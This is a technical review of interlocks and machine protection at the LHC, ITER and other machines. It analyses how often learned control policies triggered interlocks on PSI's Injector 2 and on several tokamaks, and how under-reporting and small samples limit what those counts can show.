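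Each LHC beam was designed to store 362 MJ and later stored about 430 MJ at 6.8 TeV, according to *Collimation* (2026). By Wenninger's comparison, 430 MJ is equivalent to about 95 kg of explosives. The LHC reached that figure in its last run, and CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) reports that beams last circulated on 27 June 2026, before a four-year shutdown. After the upgrade, each beam should store about 700 MJ.

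Suppose that a magnet's power supply fails and the beam starts to drift sideways.

1. Protons at the edge of the beam hit a collimator, a block of absorbing material close to the beam. The impact produces a shower of particles, which reaches a beam-loss monitor.
2. Electronics compare the monitor's signal with thresholds that depend on the beam energy and the duration of the loss. Near superconducting magnets, the thresholds aim to prevent a quench. Elsewhere they aim to prevent damage.
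3. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the monitoring system withdraws its permit from the beam interlock system. This system has 17 controllers around the 27 km ring and had 189 inputs when Wenninger described it. Two signal loops per beam run round the ring in opposite directions, so the request always takes the faster route.
4. The beam dumping system waits for a gap of 3 microseconds in the beam that contains no particles. Its fast magnets use this gap to reach full strength.
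5. Fifteen fast magnets push the beam out of its orbit, and fifteen others bend it away from the ring. A further ten sweep it across a carbon block 10 m long, the only part of the LHC that can absorb the whole beam. Without the sweep, the beam could drill a hole several metres deep.

The LHC has about 4,000 beam loss monitors of four types, according to Morales (2024) in *Beam loss limitations*. The most common type is the ionisation chamber, and *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) gives their number as about 3,700. These chambers can time a loss to within 40 microseconds and trigger a beam dump in 80. Wenninger says that extraction ends up to 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam, after the dump request. The whole sequence therefore takes at most about 350 microseconds.

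Other sensors may detect the same fault earlier or by different means. A dedicated monitor on the most critical magnet circuits responds to a current change of about one part in 10,000, before the beam has moved far. The 2020 paper also describes a planned monitor that would trigger a dump if 3 × 10¹¹ protons were lost within one turn. At 6.8 TeV, those protons carry about 0.33 MJ.

After each dump, software checks that the dumping system worked correctly and still has its full redundancy. Injection stays blocked until the operators sign off the data. By the end of 2012 the LHC had stored up to 140 MJ per beam, and Wenninger reports that no beam loss had damaged any component, which is good evidence that the whole chain works.

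### Missed trips and false trips

An interlock can miss a real fault, which endangers the machine, or stop the machine without a fault, which wastes time. Duplicating the detector reduces one kind of failure but increases the other, depending on how many detectors must agree to stop the machine.

In this invented example, each detector has a 1% chance of missing a real fault and a 5% chance of giving a false signal during a month of operation. The detectors fail independently.

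| Rule for stopping the machine | Missed fault | False stop in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 3.0% | 0.01% |

With two-out-of-three voting, the interlock misses a fault only if at least two detectors miss it. With p = 0.01, the probability is

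3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0003

This rule is popular because it does better than a single detector in both columns. It requires three detectors and a voting circuit, which can also fail.

*Architecture for Interlock Systems* (Wagner, Apollonio et al., 2011) made a similar comparison for ITER's superconducting magnets. It models a protection loop over a 30-day run. Each line of the loop contains four switches, and each switch may open falsely (10⁻⁴ per hour) or stick closed (10⁻⁵ per hour). A loop with a single line stopped the magnets needlessly in 23% of runs and missed a quench in 0.04%. With two-out-of-three voting, the figures were 14% and 0.0005%. ITER's designers were leaning towards this arrangement, partly because they could test and repair one line while the others kept working.

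The advantage of two-out-of-three voting depends on reliable components, because three lines have three times as many parts that can fail. When false openings were ten times more frequent in the model, fewer runs were completed with two-out-of-three voting than with a single line.

Machines differ greatly in how many false stops they can tolerate. Wagner and colleagues put the limit for the LHC at a few tens a year, or about 10% of its fills, because false stops there do not shorten the life of the equipment. For ITER, they expect a limit of only a few in 20 years, because every fast stop produces forces that age the magnets. With a 14% chance of a false stop per 30-day run, ITER would have one about every seventh run. If false openings were ten times rarer, the same model would give a chance of roughly 0.24%.

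The LHC's rate of false beam dumps is close to the allowed level. In 2012, faults in the protection system itself caused about 14% of the dumps above injection energy. Most of these faults came from radiation upsetting the electronics that detect quenches.

All these calculations assume that detectors fail independently. Sakharov gives the probability that two barriers both fail as

P = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁q₂

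where q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' separate failure probabilities and q_cc is the probability that one common cause disables both. If q₁ and q₂ are both 1%, independent failure of both has a probability of 0.01%. A common cause with a probability of only 0.1% raises the total to 0.11%, eleven times as much. At the LHC, the common element is the dumping system, which every monitor relies on in the end.

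When a learned policy and an interlock read the same sensors, one faulty sensor can make both fail. For example, if an interlock on Injector 2 relied on the same two beam-loss monitors as the policy, and one monitor failed at a low reading, the policy would not act to reduce the loss there and the interlock would not trip on it.

### Why a tokamak is harder to stop

ITER's plasma will carry up to 15 million amperes and hold more than 350 MJ of heat, comparable to the energy of one LHC beam. The LHC can dump its beam into a carbon block, but a tokamak has nothing similar that could safely absorb the plasma. Only the coils' magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the wall. If a coil loses its power supply, the plasma can drift into the wall and disrupt, so an interlock that shuts off a coil to protect it can cause the event operators most want to avoid.

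On a small tokamak with copper coils, this is usually acceptable. The power supply switches off when its current or the coil's calculated temperature exceeds a limit, and only that shot is lost. The overcurrent trips that ended shots on EAST under a learned policy were of this kind, although EAST's coils are superconducting.

Superconducting magnets also need protection against a quench. The part of the conductor that stops superconducting has resistance, so the current heats it, and the energy stored in the magnet can destroy it. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, describe the response at the LHC, which has to start within several milliseconds:

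- The quench protection system alerts the circuits nearby, so that they can shut down before the quench spreads to them.
- The power converter switches off. Alone, it would take minutes to drain the circuit.
- Heaters deliberately quench more of the magnet, so that the heat spreads over a larger volume.
- A switch opens and forces the current through a large resistor, which turns the stored energy into heat outside the magnet.

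Detecting a quench is harder in a tokamak than in an accelerator because the detector has to distinguish the resistive voltage of the quenched section from voltages induced by changing currents in the plasma and other coils. A learned policy that changes its coil voltages abruptly probably makes this harder and could cause false trips.

ITER's design separates the plasma control system, which operates the machine, from the interlock system, which protects the equipment. A third system protects people and handles nuclear safety. *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020) describes a central interlock that monitors the local interlocks in each plant system and coordinates them when a fault in one system affects others. Slower functions use industrial controllers, which fail into a known, safe state, and faster ones use programmable chips. For a fast discharge of the magnets, hard-wired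 loops directly connect the systems involved, without central coordination.

Brans puts the speed of the fast functions at 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas *Interlocks at ITER* (2013) gives 100 microseconds to 300 milliseconds. The 100-microsecond figure is more plausible, since a recent prototype runs a cycle of that length.

That prototype, which García Siguero presented in 2026, allows a gentler stop when a fault leaves time for one, as many do. An immediate stop puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine, because it discharges the coils through resistors as fast as possible and triggers disruption mitigation. The prototype gives each of 42 possible stop signals a table of deadlines for up to 32 protective actions. On receiving a signal, the plasma control system tries to end the plasma gently while counters run down to the deadlines, when the actions are forced.

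Suppose a cooling fault sets a deadline of 60 seconds for discharging the coils. After 20 seconds, the counter stands at 40. If a second fault then sets a deadline of 10 seconds, the counter drops to 10. A later fault with a deadline of 30 seconds would not extend the countdown. Once started, a countdown continues until the pulse has ended.

The interlock guarantees that the pulse ends, but it relies on the plasma control system to end it gently. A learned policy that caused the fault might still be commanding the coils during the countdown, so the supervisor would have to remove it from control as soon as the stop signal arrived and hand the shutdown to a conventional controller. The prototype has run only on a test platform, so there is no operating experience yet. ITER will need the finished system when it starts commissioning its magnets.

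### The case for relying on interlocks

No one can currently prove that a large neural network will never send a harmful command. An independent interlock makes such a proof less necessary because it responds to the coil current or the beam loss, whether a network, a software bug or an operator caused the problem. CERN's *ITER* (2016), a set of slides on ITER's interlocks, states the aim that no failure of the conventional controls can seriously damage the machine. If the interlocks meet this aim, replacing a conventional controller with a network adds another way for the controls to fail, but the worst outcome stays the same.

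Protection engineers already plan for bad commands. Schmidt's list of LHC failures includes an operator who requests an angle of 0.01 milliradians instead of 0.001, and a control system that requests the maximum voltage with the wrong sign. Such a request can change a magnet's current faster than a power failure does, and the current initially falls twice as fast if the wrong voltage is as large as the normal one. For the LHC's most critical magnets, the beam would then move by one standard deviation of its width in about 0.35 milliseconds. The nearest collimators are five to six standard deviations away, so the protection system still has time to respond.

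The argument requires that the interlock monitors every quantity that can cause damage and acts in time, and that the machine tolerates the stop. Injector 2 at low current comes close to meeting these conditions. Once the supply of protons stops, the last ones leave within 89 turns. ITER tolerates stops poorly because its magnets can withstand only a limited number of fast ones.

### Where the argument breaks down

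How often an interlock fails in service depends on both its reliability and how often it has to act. If a protection chain fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year, engineers can expect one failure in 10,000 years. A policy that provokes three trips a day makes about 1,100 demands a year, which cuts the expected time to a failure to about nine years. An analysis that was adequate for a conventional controller may therefore be inadequate for a learned one, even if the interlock is unchanged. Penalties, clipping and safety filters help by reducing the number of demands.

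Trips also reduce operating time. *Obtaining a record luminosity production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025* (Wenninger, 2026) reports that at least 1.8 hours pass between a beam dump and the next data taking at the LHC. An interlock does not keep the experiment running, so a policy that trips the machine twice a day is useless there even if it never damages anything.

Whether frequent trips wear out the hardware depends on the machine. *Balancing Stability and Ambition* (Felsberger, Asko and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of ageing across the LHC as a whole during its last run. Long repairs, often of weaknesses introduced by recent upgrades, caused most of the downtime. This suggests that a large accelerator can withstand many beam dumps, although the analysis did not isolate their effect. On ITER, a policy that caused one fast stop a year would cause 20 over the machine's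 life, several times the expected allowance.

Some failures happen too fast for any interlock to stop them. At the LHC, the dumping magnets may fire by themselves at the wrong moment and sweep part of the beam across the machine. Engineers expected this to happen about once a year and installed absorbers in the path of the swept beam.

Restricting which actuators a learned policy may command also protects the machine. If the policy commands only slow magnets, its worst mistake develops slowly enough for the interlock to act. Vertical control of an elongated plasma requires fast actuators, so a policy that performs it cannot be restricted to slow magnets. In that case, an interlock can limit the damage to the coils and power supplies, but will usually act too late to save the plasma.

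Losses that stay below the thresholds can also do harm. If training penalises each trip heavily but ignores smaller losses, a policy may learn to run just under the trip level. A loss held at 90% of the threshold for eight hours never triggers the interlock, yet it can make components more radioactive than a brief loss that trips it. The LHC's thresholds depend on how long a loss lasts, which partly addresses this problem. The budget on total lost beam described earlier would address it more directly.

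An interlock protects only against faults that someone has thought of. On 19 September 2008, during tests without beam, a faulty soldered joint between two LHC magnets caused an electric arc. Helium coolant then escaped much faster than in the worst case judged credible in an earlier risk analysis. The accident released about 600 MJ of magnetic energy and damaged about 700 metres of the machine. Engineers had to repair or replace 53 magnets, and the LHC did not restart until November 2009.

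A learned policy could find a harmful combination of commands that no operator has tried and that is not on the list of known faults. Todd and Kwiatkowski recommend keeping a catalogue of the event chains that lead from a fault to damage, checking it against every activation of the protection system, and repeating the risk analysis when a new chain appears. A group testing a learned policy could do this after every trip and after runs in which a signal came close to its limit.

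## How often limits and interlocks were triggered

The Injector 2 group's software at PSI logged the time, type and cause of each interlock, and Haj Tahar and colleagues published totals for five configurations of the machine. Reports on the other experiments with learned policies include much less information, ranging from a mention of a single lost plasma to no mention of events at all.

### The Injector 2 campaign

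The campaign ran from 28 April to 8 May 2025, after one day of preparatory tests. Its five configurations differed in the number of turns the protons made before leaving the cyclotron. At lower resonator voltages, the protons gain less energy per turn, so they need more turns to reach 72 MeV, and the last turns lie closer together. A thin plate called the septum must fit between the last turn and the one before it, so closely spaced turns make beam loss more likely.

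With all four resonators running, the protons made 60 turns. With three, they made 72, 73 or 74, depending on the voltage of one resonator. With two, they made 89. The two-resonator setup stood in for a machine with failed resonators.

On a typical day, operators set up the turn number in the morning and tuned the beam at 2 mA. The group then trained a policy at 20 µA for several hours. Trained policies also controlled the machine overnight.

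Before training, the group scanned the main coil current and the voltage of one resonator by hand, because these two settings affect the beam most. It then chose the policy's ranges for them to leave some margin before an interlock would trigger. The reward discouraged large trim coil currents and included a large penalty for triggering an interlock, but the group does not give the size of that penalty.

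Each episode began with a reset of about 40 seconds that returned the machine to a valid starting condition. The policy then had up to 40 steps of 10 seconds each to reach a reward above −0.08. Under the reward formula described earlier, a beam loss 4.8 units above its reference would by itself lower the reward to −0.08. If the units are nanoamperes, as in the group's other loss figures, successful episodes ended with losses far below the machine's high-loss warning level of 30 nA.

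### The software interlock

The group added its own interlock to the standard protection at PSI. The software raised an interlock when

- a phase probe, which measures the beam's timing, gave an invalid or out-of-range reading,
- a loss signal passed its threshold or returned an undefined value, or
- the extracted beam current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%.

The software first returned the machine to the last valid command, with a small random change to stop it from oscillating around the same point. If the beam did not recover within the allowed time, the software raised a second interlock and withdrew the policy. It then waited until the extracted current had stayed within 20% of its nominal value for at least 40 seconds.

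Freezing the settings requires no second controller, because a cyclotron usually keeps its beam when its settings are fixed. The same approach would not protect a tokamak for long. On the HL-3 tokamak, the plasma began to oscillate when the coil voltages were frozen for 30 milliseconds.

The software interlock was not independent of the policy, because both used the phase probes, two of the three loss signals and the extracted current. Only the interlock used the third loss signal, which came from the collimators in front of the septum. The site's own protection therefore remained the outermost layer.

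A 20% threshold also allows more lost power as the beam current rises. If the missing protons all strike the machine near full energy, a 20% drop deposits about 0.3 kW at 20 µA but 11.5 kW at 800 µA. At high current, the loss monitors have to detect the problem well before the current monitor does.

### Interlocks during training

The group considered a policy converged from the point after which it solved every episode in at most 10 steps. The last column gives rates calculated from the published counts.

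| Turns | Active resonators | Steps to convergence | Interlocks in total | Of these, after convergence | Per 100 steps before convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 535 (4.0 h) | 21 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 73 | 3 | 291 (2.3 h) | 12 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 74 | 3 | 1,117 (5.8 h) | 51 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 89 | 2 | 114 (0.9 h) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 217 (2.1 h) | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| All | | 2,274 (15.1 h) | 88 | 7 | 3.6 |

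Before convergence, the policies triggered 81 interlocks in 2,274 steps, or about one every 28 steps. Including the resets, this was between five and six an hour.

Training triggered interlocks at almost the same rate per step at 73 and 74 turns. The total was 12 at 73 turns and 51 at 74 because training at 74 turns took nearly four times as many steps. The group had started the 74-turn policy from the one trained at 73 turns, but the earlier training transferred poorly because of the one-turn difference.

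The run at 89 turns triggered no interlocks in 114 steps, but it was too short to show that the policy was safer there. Operators found this configuration, which had only two resonators, the most difficult. At the average rate of the other four runs, 114 steps would produce about four interlocks, and a run with none would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. At the lower rate seen at 60 turns, it would happen about 20% of the time. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6 interlocks per 100 steps.

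The published account of this run is also inconsistent. The summary table lists the policy as pretrained, but according to the text, the pretrained policy learned unstably at 89 turns and the one trained from scratch converged in 114 steps without an interlock. The conclusions match the text, so the table is probably wrong. A reader trying to reduce interlocks could conclude from the table alone that pretraining produced the safest run of the campaign.

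The total of 88 interlocks also leaves out two of the seven training runs, so it is probably too low for the whole campaign. At both 73 and 89 turns, the group trained one policy from scratch and another that it had pretrained on a model of the machine. It published interlock counts only for the better run in each pair, which was the pretrained one at 73 turns and the one from scratch at 89. The other two learned more slowly or less stably, so they may well have triggered more interlocks.

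Three runs continued well past convergence, so a rate after convergence is available for them:

| Turns | Steps after convergence | Interlocks | Per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 425 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 73 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| 74 | 383 | 3 | 0.8 |
| All three | 977 | 6 | 0.6 |

Before convergence, the same three runs averaged 4.0 interlocks per 100 steps, so the rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier value. Some of this fall follows from how convergence is defined. An interlock tends to lengthen an episode, and any episode longer than 10 steps delays the point of convergence, so the period after that point is bound to show fewer interlocks per step than the period before it.

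The published totals combine mild interlocks, which ended with a return to the last valid command, and serious ones, which ended with the withdrawal of the policy, although the software logged which outcome each interlock had. The group mentions that the random resets sometimes triggered interlocks, but the totals do not count these separately.

Six of the ten authors, including the first, work for Transmutex, a Swiss company developing nuclear reactors driven by proton accelerators. Such reactors need beam interruptions to be orders of magnitude rarer than at present high-power accelerators, so the company has an interest in showing that learned control is reliable. The other four authors work at PSI. The group did, however, publish unfavourable results, including the 51 interlocks at 74 turns and the failed pretraining at 89 turns.

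### Overnight runs and higher beam currents

The trained policy triggered no interlocks when it controlled the machine overnight at 74, 89 and 60 turns, without further learning or random exploration. The group occasionally disturbed the settings on purpose to imitate drift, and the policy corrected them. At 74 turns, the beam losses rose gradually during the night, and about 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought them back to almost zero. For the other two nights, the group had raised the policy's target reward from −0.08 to −0.06, and the losses stayed low.

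If each night lasted the planned 12 hours, the policy ran for 36 hours without an interlock. This is the campaign's best evidence of reliability, but a policy that averaged one interlock per night could still go three nights without one.

At the interlock rate measured in training after convergence, a policy acting every 10 seconds would have triggered about 26 interlocks each night, far more than occurred. Most of the interlocks in training after convergence therefore probably came from random exploration and resets, neither of which a finished policy needs.

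On the last day, the group took a policy it had trained only at 20 µA and tested it at higher currents in the 60-turn configuration. At each current, a random change of settings disturbed the beam, and the policy had to restore it.

| Beam current | Beam power | Loss after the disturbance | Loss after recovery | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µA | 3.6 kW | 0.2 nA | 0.2 nA | 1 |
| 100 µA | 7.2 kW | 2.0 nA | 0.2 nA | 3 |
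| 200 µA | 14 kW | 0.2 nA | 0.2 nA | 1 |
| 300 µA | 22 kW | 95 nA | 0.3 nA | 3 |
| 500 µA | 36 kW | 7.0 nA | 0.2 nA | 3 |
| 800 µA | 58 kW | 23 nA | 0.3 nA | 5 |

The policy triggered no interlocks in these tests, but the six recoveries took only 16 steps in total. Even at the training rate of 3.6 interlocks per 100 steps, 16 steps would pass without one more than half the time. The tests give stronger evidence that the policy, trained at 20 µA, could reduce losses at forty times that current.

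Above 300 µA, some of the random disturbances produced unsafe settings and triggered interlocks before the policy could respond. The group does not report how often this happened. It then narrowed the policy's ranges and reduced the largest permitted step, so the absence of interlocks at 500 and 800 µA may be due as much to these tighter bounds as to the policy. At 300 µA, the loss after the disturbance was three times the warning level but caused no interlock, so the interlock threshold was presumably higher than 95 nA.

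Injector 2 has not yet run under a learned policy at its full current. The campaign plan extended the last stage into the milliampere range, but the tests stopped at 800 µA, 40% of the current at which operators set up the machine. The group also mentions hundreds of hours of machine-learning operation, but the durations it lists add up to about 60 hours.

### The operators' interlocks

Operators triggered interlocks too when they changed the number of turns.

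| Change of turns | Interlocks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 73 | 3 | 10 min |
| 73 to 74 | 3 | 9 min |
| 74 to 89 | 7 | 47 min |
| 89 to 60 | 0 | 10 min |
| Total | 13 | 76 min |

Operators triggered about 10 interlocks per hour, twice as many as the policies did before convergence. But operators triggered about three per finished configuration, compared with almost 18 per trained policy.

Neither comparison is fair, because the tasks differed. The operators moved the whole machine from one configuration to another, changing the resonator voltages and sometimes the position of a collimator or the septum. The policies started from configurations that the operators had already tuned, and learned to correct disturbances around them.

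Operators optimised the beam at 2 mA, a hundred times the training current, so the same fractional loss deposited a hundred times as much power. It is also unclear whether the operators' count includes the group's software interlock or only the site's own protection.

Haj Tahar and colleagues warn against using the training curves to compare policies with operators, who generally changed the number of turns faster than a policy could learn. A trained policy can correct drift all night without an operator, but only at the number of turns it was trained on.

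### Over ten shots on EXL-50U

*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* describes more than 10 shots on the EXL-50U tokamak in which a learned policy controlled the plasma current and position.

The group trained the policy on a simplified model that treats the plasma as a ring of current that can move but not change shape. A million training steps took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. Before the experiment, the group added measurement noise of 6 kA and 2 cm and a delay of 2 milliseconds to the simulation, and the policy still held the plasma, with moderate vertical oscillations.

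In shot 12204, the policy took over at 300 milliseconds through a 10 millisecond blend and kept control until 950 milliseconds. Its training episodes had lasted only 100. The group compared this shot with one under conventional control:

| From 500 to 800 ms | Conventional control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in radial position | 16 mm | 5 mm |
| Largest error in radial position | 28 mm | 17 mm |
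| Mean error in plasma current | 5.8 kA | 5.9 kA |
| Largest error in plasma current | 19 kA | 32 kA |

The policy held the position better, but its largest error in the plasma current was 6% of the 500 kA target. The comparison leaves out the first 200 milliseconds after the handover, when large errors are most likely. The published figures for the policy's reduction in mean squared error in radial position are also inconsistent, at 41% in the text and 83% when calculated from the accompanying table.

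All of these figures come from plasmas that rested against a solid limiter. The group also tried the policy on plasmas with an X-point, but reports that the policy could not fully sustain them, which it attributes to the rigid model leaving out changes of shape. Some of those shots must therefore have ended badly or needed rescue, but the group does not report how many did or how they ended.

The paper describes a fallback controller and an interlock as necessary to protect the machine, but does not report whether either was ever triggered. Operators chose between the policy and the conventional controller before the shot, and the choice stayed fixed during the main phase.

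### Lost plasmas and tripped coils on other tokamaks

Tracey and colleagues report four new shots on TCV, including the one described earlier that ended in a vertical instability. In that shot, the policy formed a plasma with two X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to within 6.7 cm of each other. The vertical oscillations then grew, and the boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points until control was lost. In two of the other shots, the policy had to hold a simple shape for one second, and in the fourth it followed a longer sequence of shapes. One loss in four shots is compatible with a true loss rate between 0.6% and 81%. The four shots also differed in difficulty, so a single rate describes them poorly.

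Subbotin and colleagues do not report how often their policy's commands reached their bounds on DIII-D, or whether any shot ended early. They give detailed error statistics for 11 shots, all with the same target shape and a plasma current of 1 million amperes. To exclude transient effects, the statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of the policy's control in each shot, 1.1 seconds in total, so they would not show whether a coil had reached its limit earlier. An earlier session added at least three shots, including the one in which the boundary moved towards the wall.

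Wu and colleagues report that disruptions were frequent after HL-3 returned to conventional control in their first campaign, but they do not say how many occurred. The policy sent 17 voltages every millisecond, so the six shots they describe contain about 18,000 commands. Any of these could have exceeded the limit of 20 volts per millisecond, and the software would have silently clipped it.

The clearest record of a triggered hardware limit comes from EAST, where two of the shots that Wang and Wang describe ended when a coil exceeded its current limit. A paper is much more likely to report a trip that ends a shot than a clipped voltage or a coil that reached 95% of its limit.

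### Accelerators at CERN, FERMI and elsewhere

According to Anzalone, the first online training of such policies at CERN took place on the AWAKE plasma accelerator and the LINAC4 linear accelerator. At AWAKE, a policy with 11 settings to adjust took about 350 steps, or half an hour of beam time, to learn to correct the beam's path. The software reset the episode whenever a command broke an operational bound. The policy learned the bounds by breaking them, so each reset is the kind of event the PSI group counted. Anzalone does not give the number of resets. At the Injector 2 rate before convergence, 350 steps would produce about 12 resets, but the machines and their bounds are too different for this to be more than an illustration.

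A second policy for AWAKE was trained only in simulation. On the real machine, it brought the path error below 2 mm within one or two steps, matching the policy trained online. Training in simulation avoids exploration with real beam, the phase in which 81 of Injector 2's 88 interlocks occurred.

At ARES, an electron accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, policies trained for millions of simulated steps and then tuned the real beam without further training. The incoming beam and magnet misalignments varied between simulated episodes because neither can be measured on the machine. On CAFe II, a superconducting linear accelerator, a policy trained in simulation corrected the beam's path in about a tenth of the time experts needed. These results concern speed and accuracy, and Anzalone does not mention trips in either case.

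A policy at FERMI, a free-electron laser near Trieste, was trained on the machine itself, without simulation. It adjusted up to five settings and improved the laser's output within a few hundred steps. Anzalone reports that it tolerated machine faults modestly well, which suggests that some occurred, but gives no count.

A policy can also fail without triggering a limit or interlock, so trigger counts do not include every failure. In a separate study on the AWAKE electron line, policies tested weeks or months after training needed more steps than before or never reached a good setting, because the machine's response had drifted. The gradual rise in losses during the 74-turn night on Injector 2 was a milder case.

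Interlock rates per decision aren't comparable between machines that run at different speeds, so a rate per hour of beam is more useful. The policy at the KARA storage ring completes its loop in 2.8 microseconds and so can make about 357,000 decisions per second. At 3.6 interlocks per 100 decisions, it would trigger almost 13,000 every second. For a learned controller that ran at the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory in 2025, the counterpart of a trip is a loss of lock, in which the mirrors move too far for the laser light to stay in resonance between them. The comparison below leaves out both systems because finding how often they had such events would require the original papers.

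### What the groups report

| Machine and source | Runs | Time under learned control | Events reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 2, Haj Tahar and colleagues | 7 training runs, 3 nights, 6 tests at higher current | About 60 h | 88 interlocks in 5 training runs, none overnight | Interlocks in 2 training runs and in resets at high current |
| TCV, Tracey and colleagues | 4 shots | Up to about 1 s in three shots, longer sequence in one | 1 disruption | Clipped commands, coils near their limits |
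| DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues | At least 14 shots | Up to 3 s per shot | Boundary close to the wall in 1 shot | Clipped commands, trips, lost plasmas |
| HL-3, Wu and colleagues | At least 6 shots | About 1.1 s in total | "Frequent" disruptions after control returned | Number of disruptions, clipped commands |
| EXL-50U, *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning* | More than 10 shots | Up to 0.65 s per shot | Plasmas with an X-point not fully sustained | Number of failed shots, trips, saturated supplies |
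| EAST, Wang and Wang | At least 3 shots | About 2 s in the first, longer in later ones | 2 coil overcurrents | Clipped commands |
| AWAKE and LINAC4, as described by Anzalone | Online training on both | About 0.5 h for one run at AWAKE | Resets after broken bounds | No count in the survey |
| FERMI, as described by Anzalone | Training on two tasks | A few hundred steps | Some tolerance of machine faults | No count in the survey |

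The last two rows are based on a survey, and the original papers may contain more information. The tokamak experiments total seconds of learned control, compared with tens of hours on Injector 2. A second of plasma contains up to 10,000 control steps, but successive steps are so similar that they add little independent evidence.

### Why a missing count is not a zero

An experiment can reach its limits often without the paper mentioning it. A software clip runs thousands of times per second and normally leaves no record unless someone programs a counter. A machine's protection system usually keeps its own log, which the group that trained the policy may never examine. Papers also have limited space, and shots that ended early for routine reasons are the first to be left out.

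Suppose that 20 groups each test a learned policy and 10 of them have a trip, but only four report it. Of the 16 papers that mention no trip, six (38%) come from experiments that had one. A reader who assumed that none of those 16 experiments had a trip would conclude that 20% of all the experiments had one, when half of them did.

The published counts make groups that count interlocks carefully look worse. Injector 2 has by far the highest total in the table because its software counted every interlock, including ones that a rollback resolved within seconds. The table does not show that its policy was more dangerous than one on a tokamak whose group published no count.

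### What a few runs can show

Even a true zero says little when there are few runs. If each run has a probability p of an event and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs pass without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that still gives this a chance of at least 5% is the 95% upper bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without an event | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
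|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 11 | 24% | 27% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Subbotin and colleagues do not state that their 11 DIII-D shots were free of events. Even if they were, the true rate could be as high as 24%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 event-free shots.

The bound also applies only to runs like the ones tested. The 11 shots shared a target shape and a plasma current, so they are weak evidence about a different shape, and repeating the same shot adds less information than the formula assumes. On Injector 2, three nights without an interlock, each in a different configuration, give an upper bound of 63% on the chance of at least one interlock in a night, if the nights are comparable.

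Finding out whether a learned policy is worse than a conventional controller takes even more runs. If a conventional controller loses the plasma in 5% of shots and a policy in 10%, a standard test with the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 430 shots with each controller. ASDEX Upgrade needs 20 minutes per shot, so the test would take nearly 290 hours of operation there, and no group is likely to run it just to compare the two controllers.

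Comparing policies takes much less data when events are frequent. If interlocks are independent, the same test needs about 1,300 steps with each policy to distinguish a rate of 3.6 interlocks per 100 steps from half that rate. At the pace of the Injector 2 campaign, including resets, that takes between eight and nine hours of beam time per policy.
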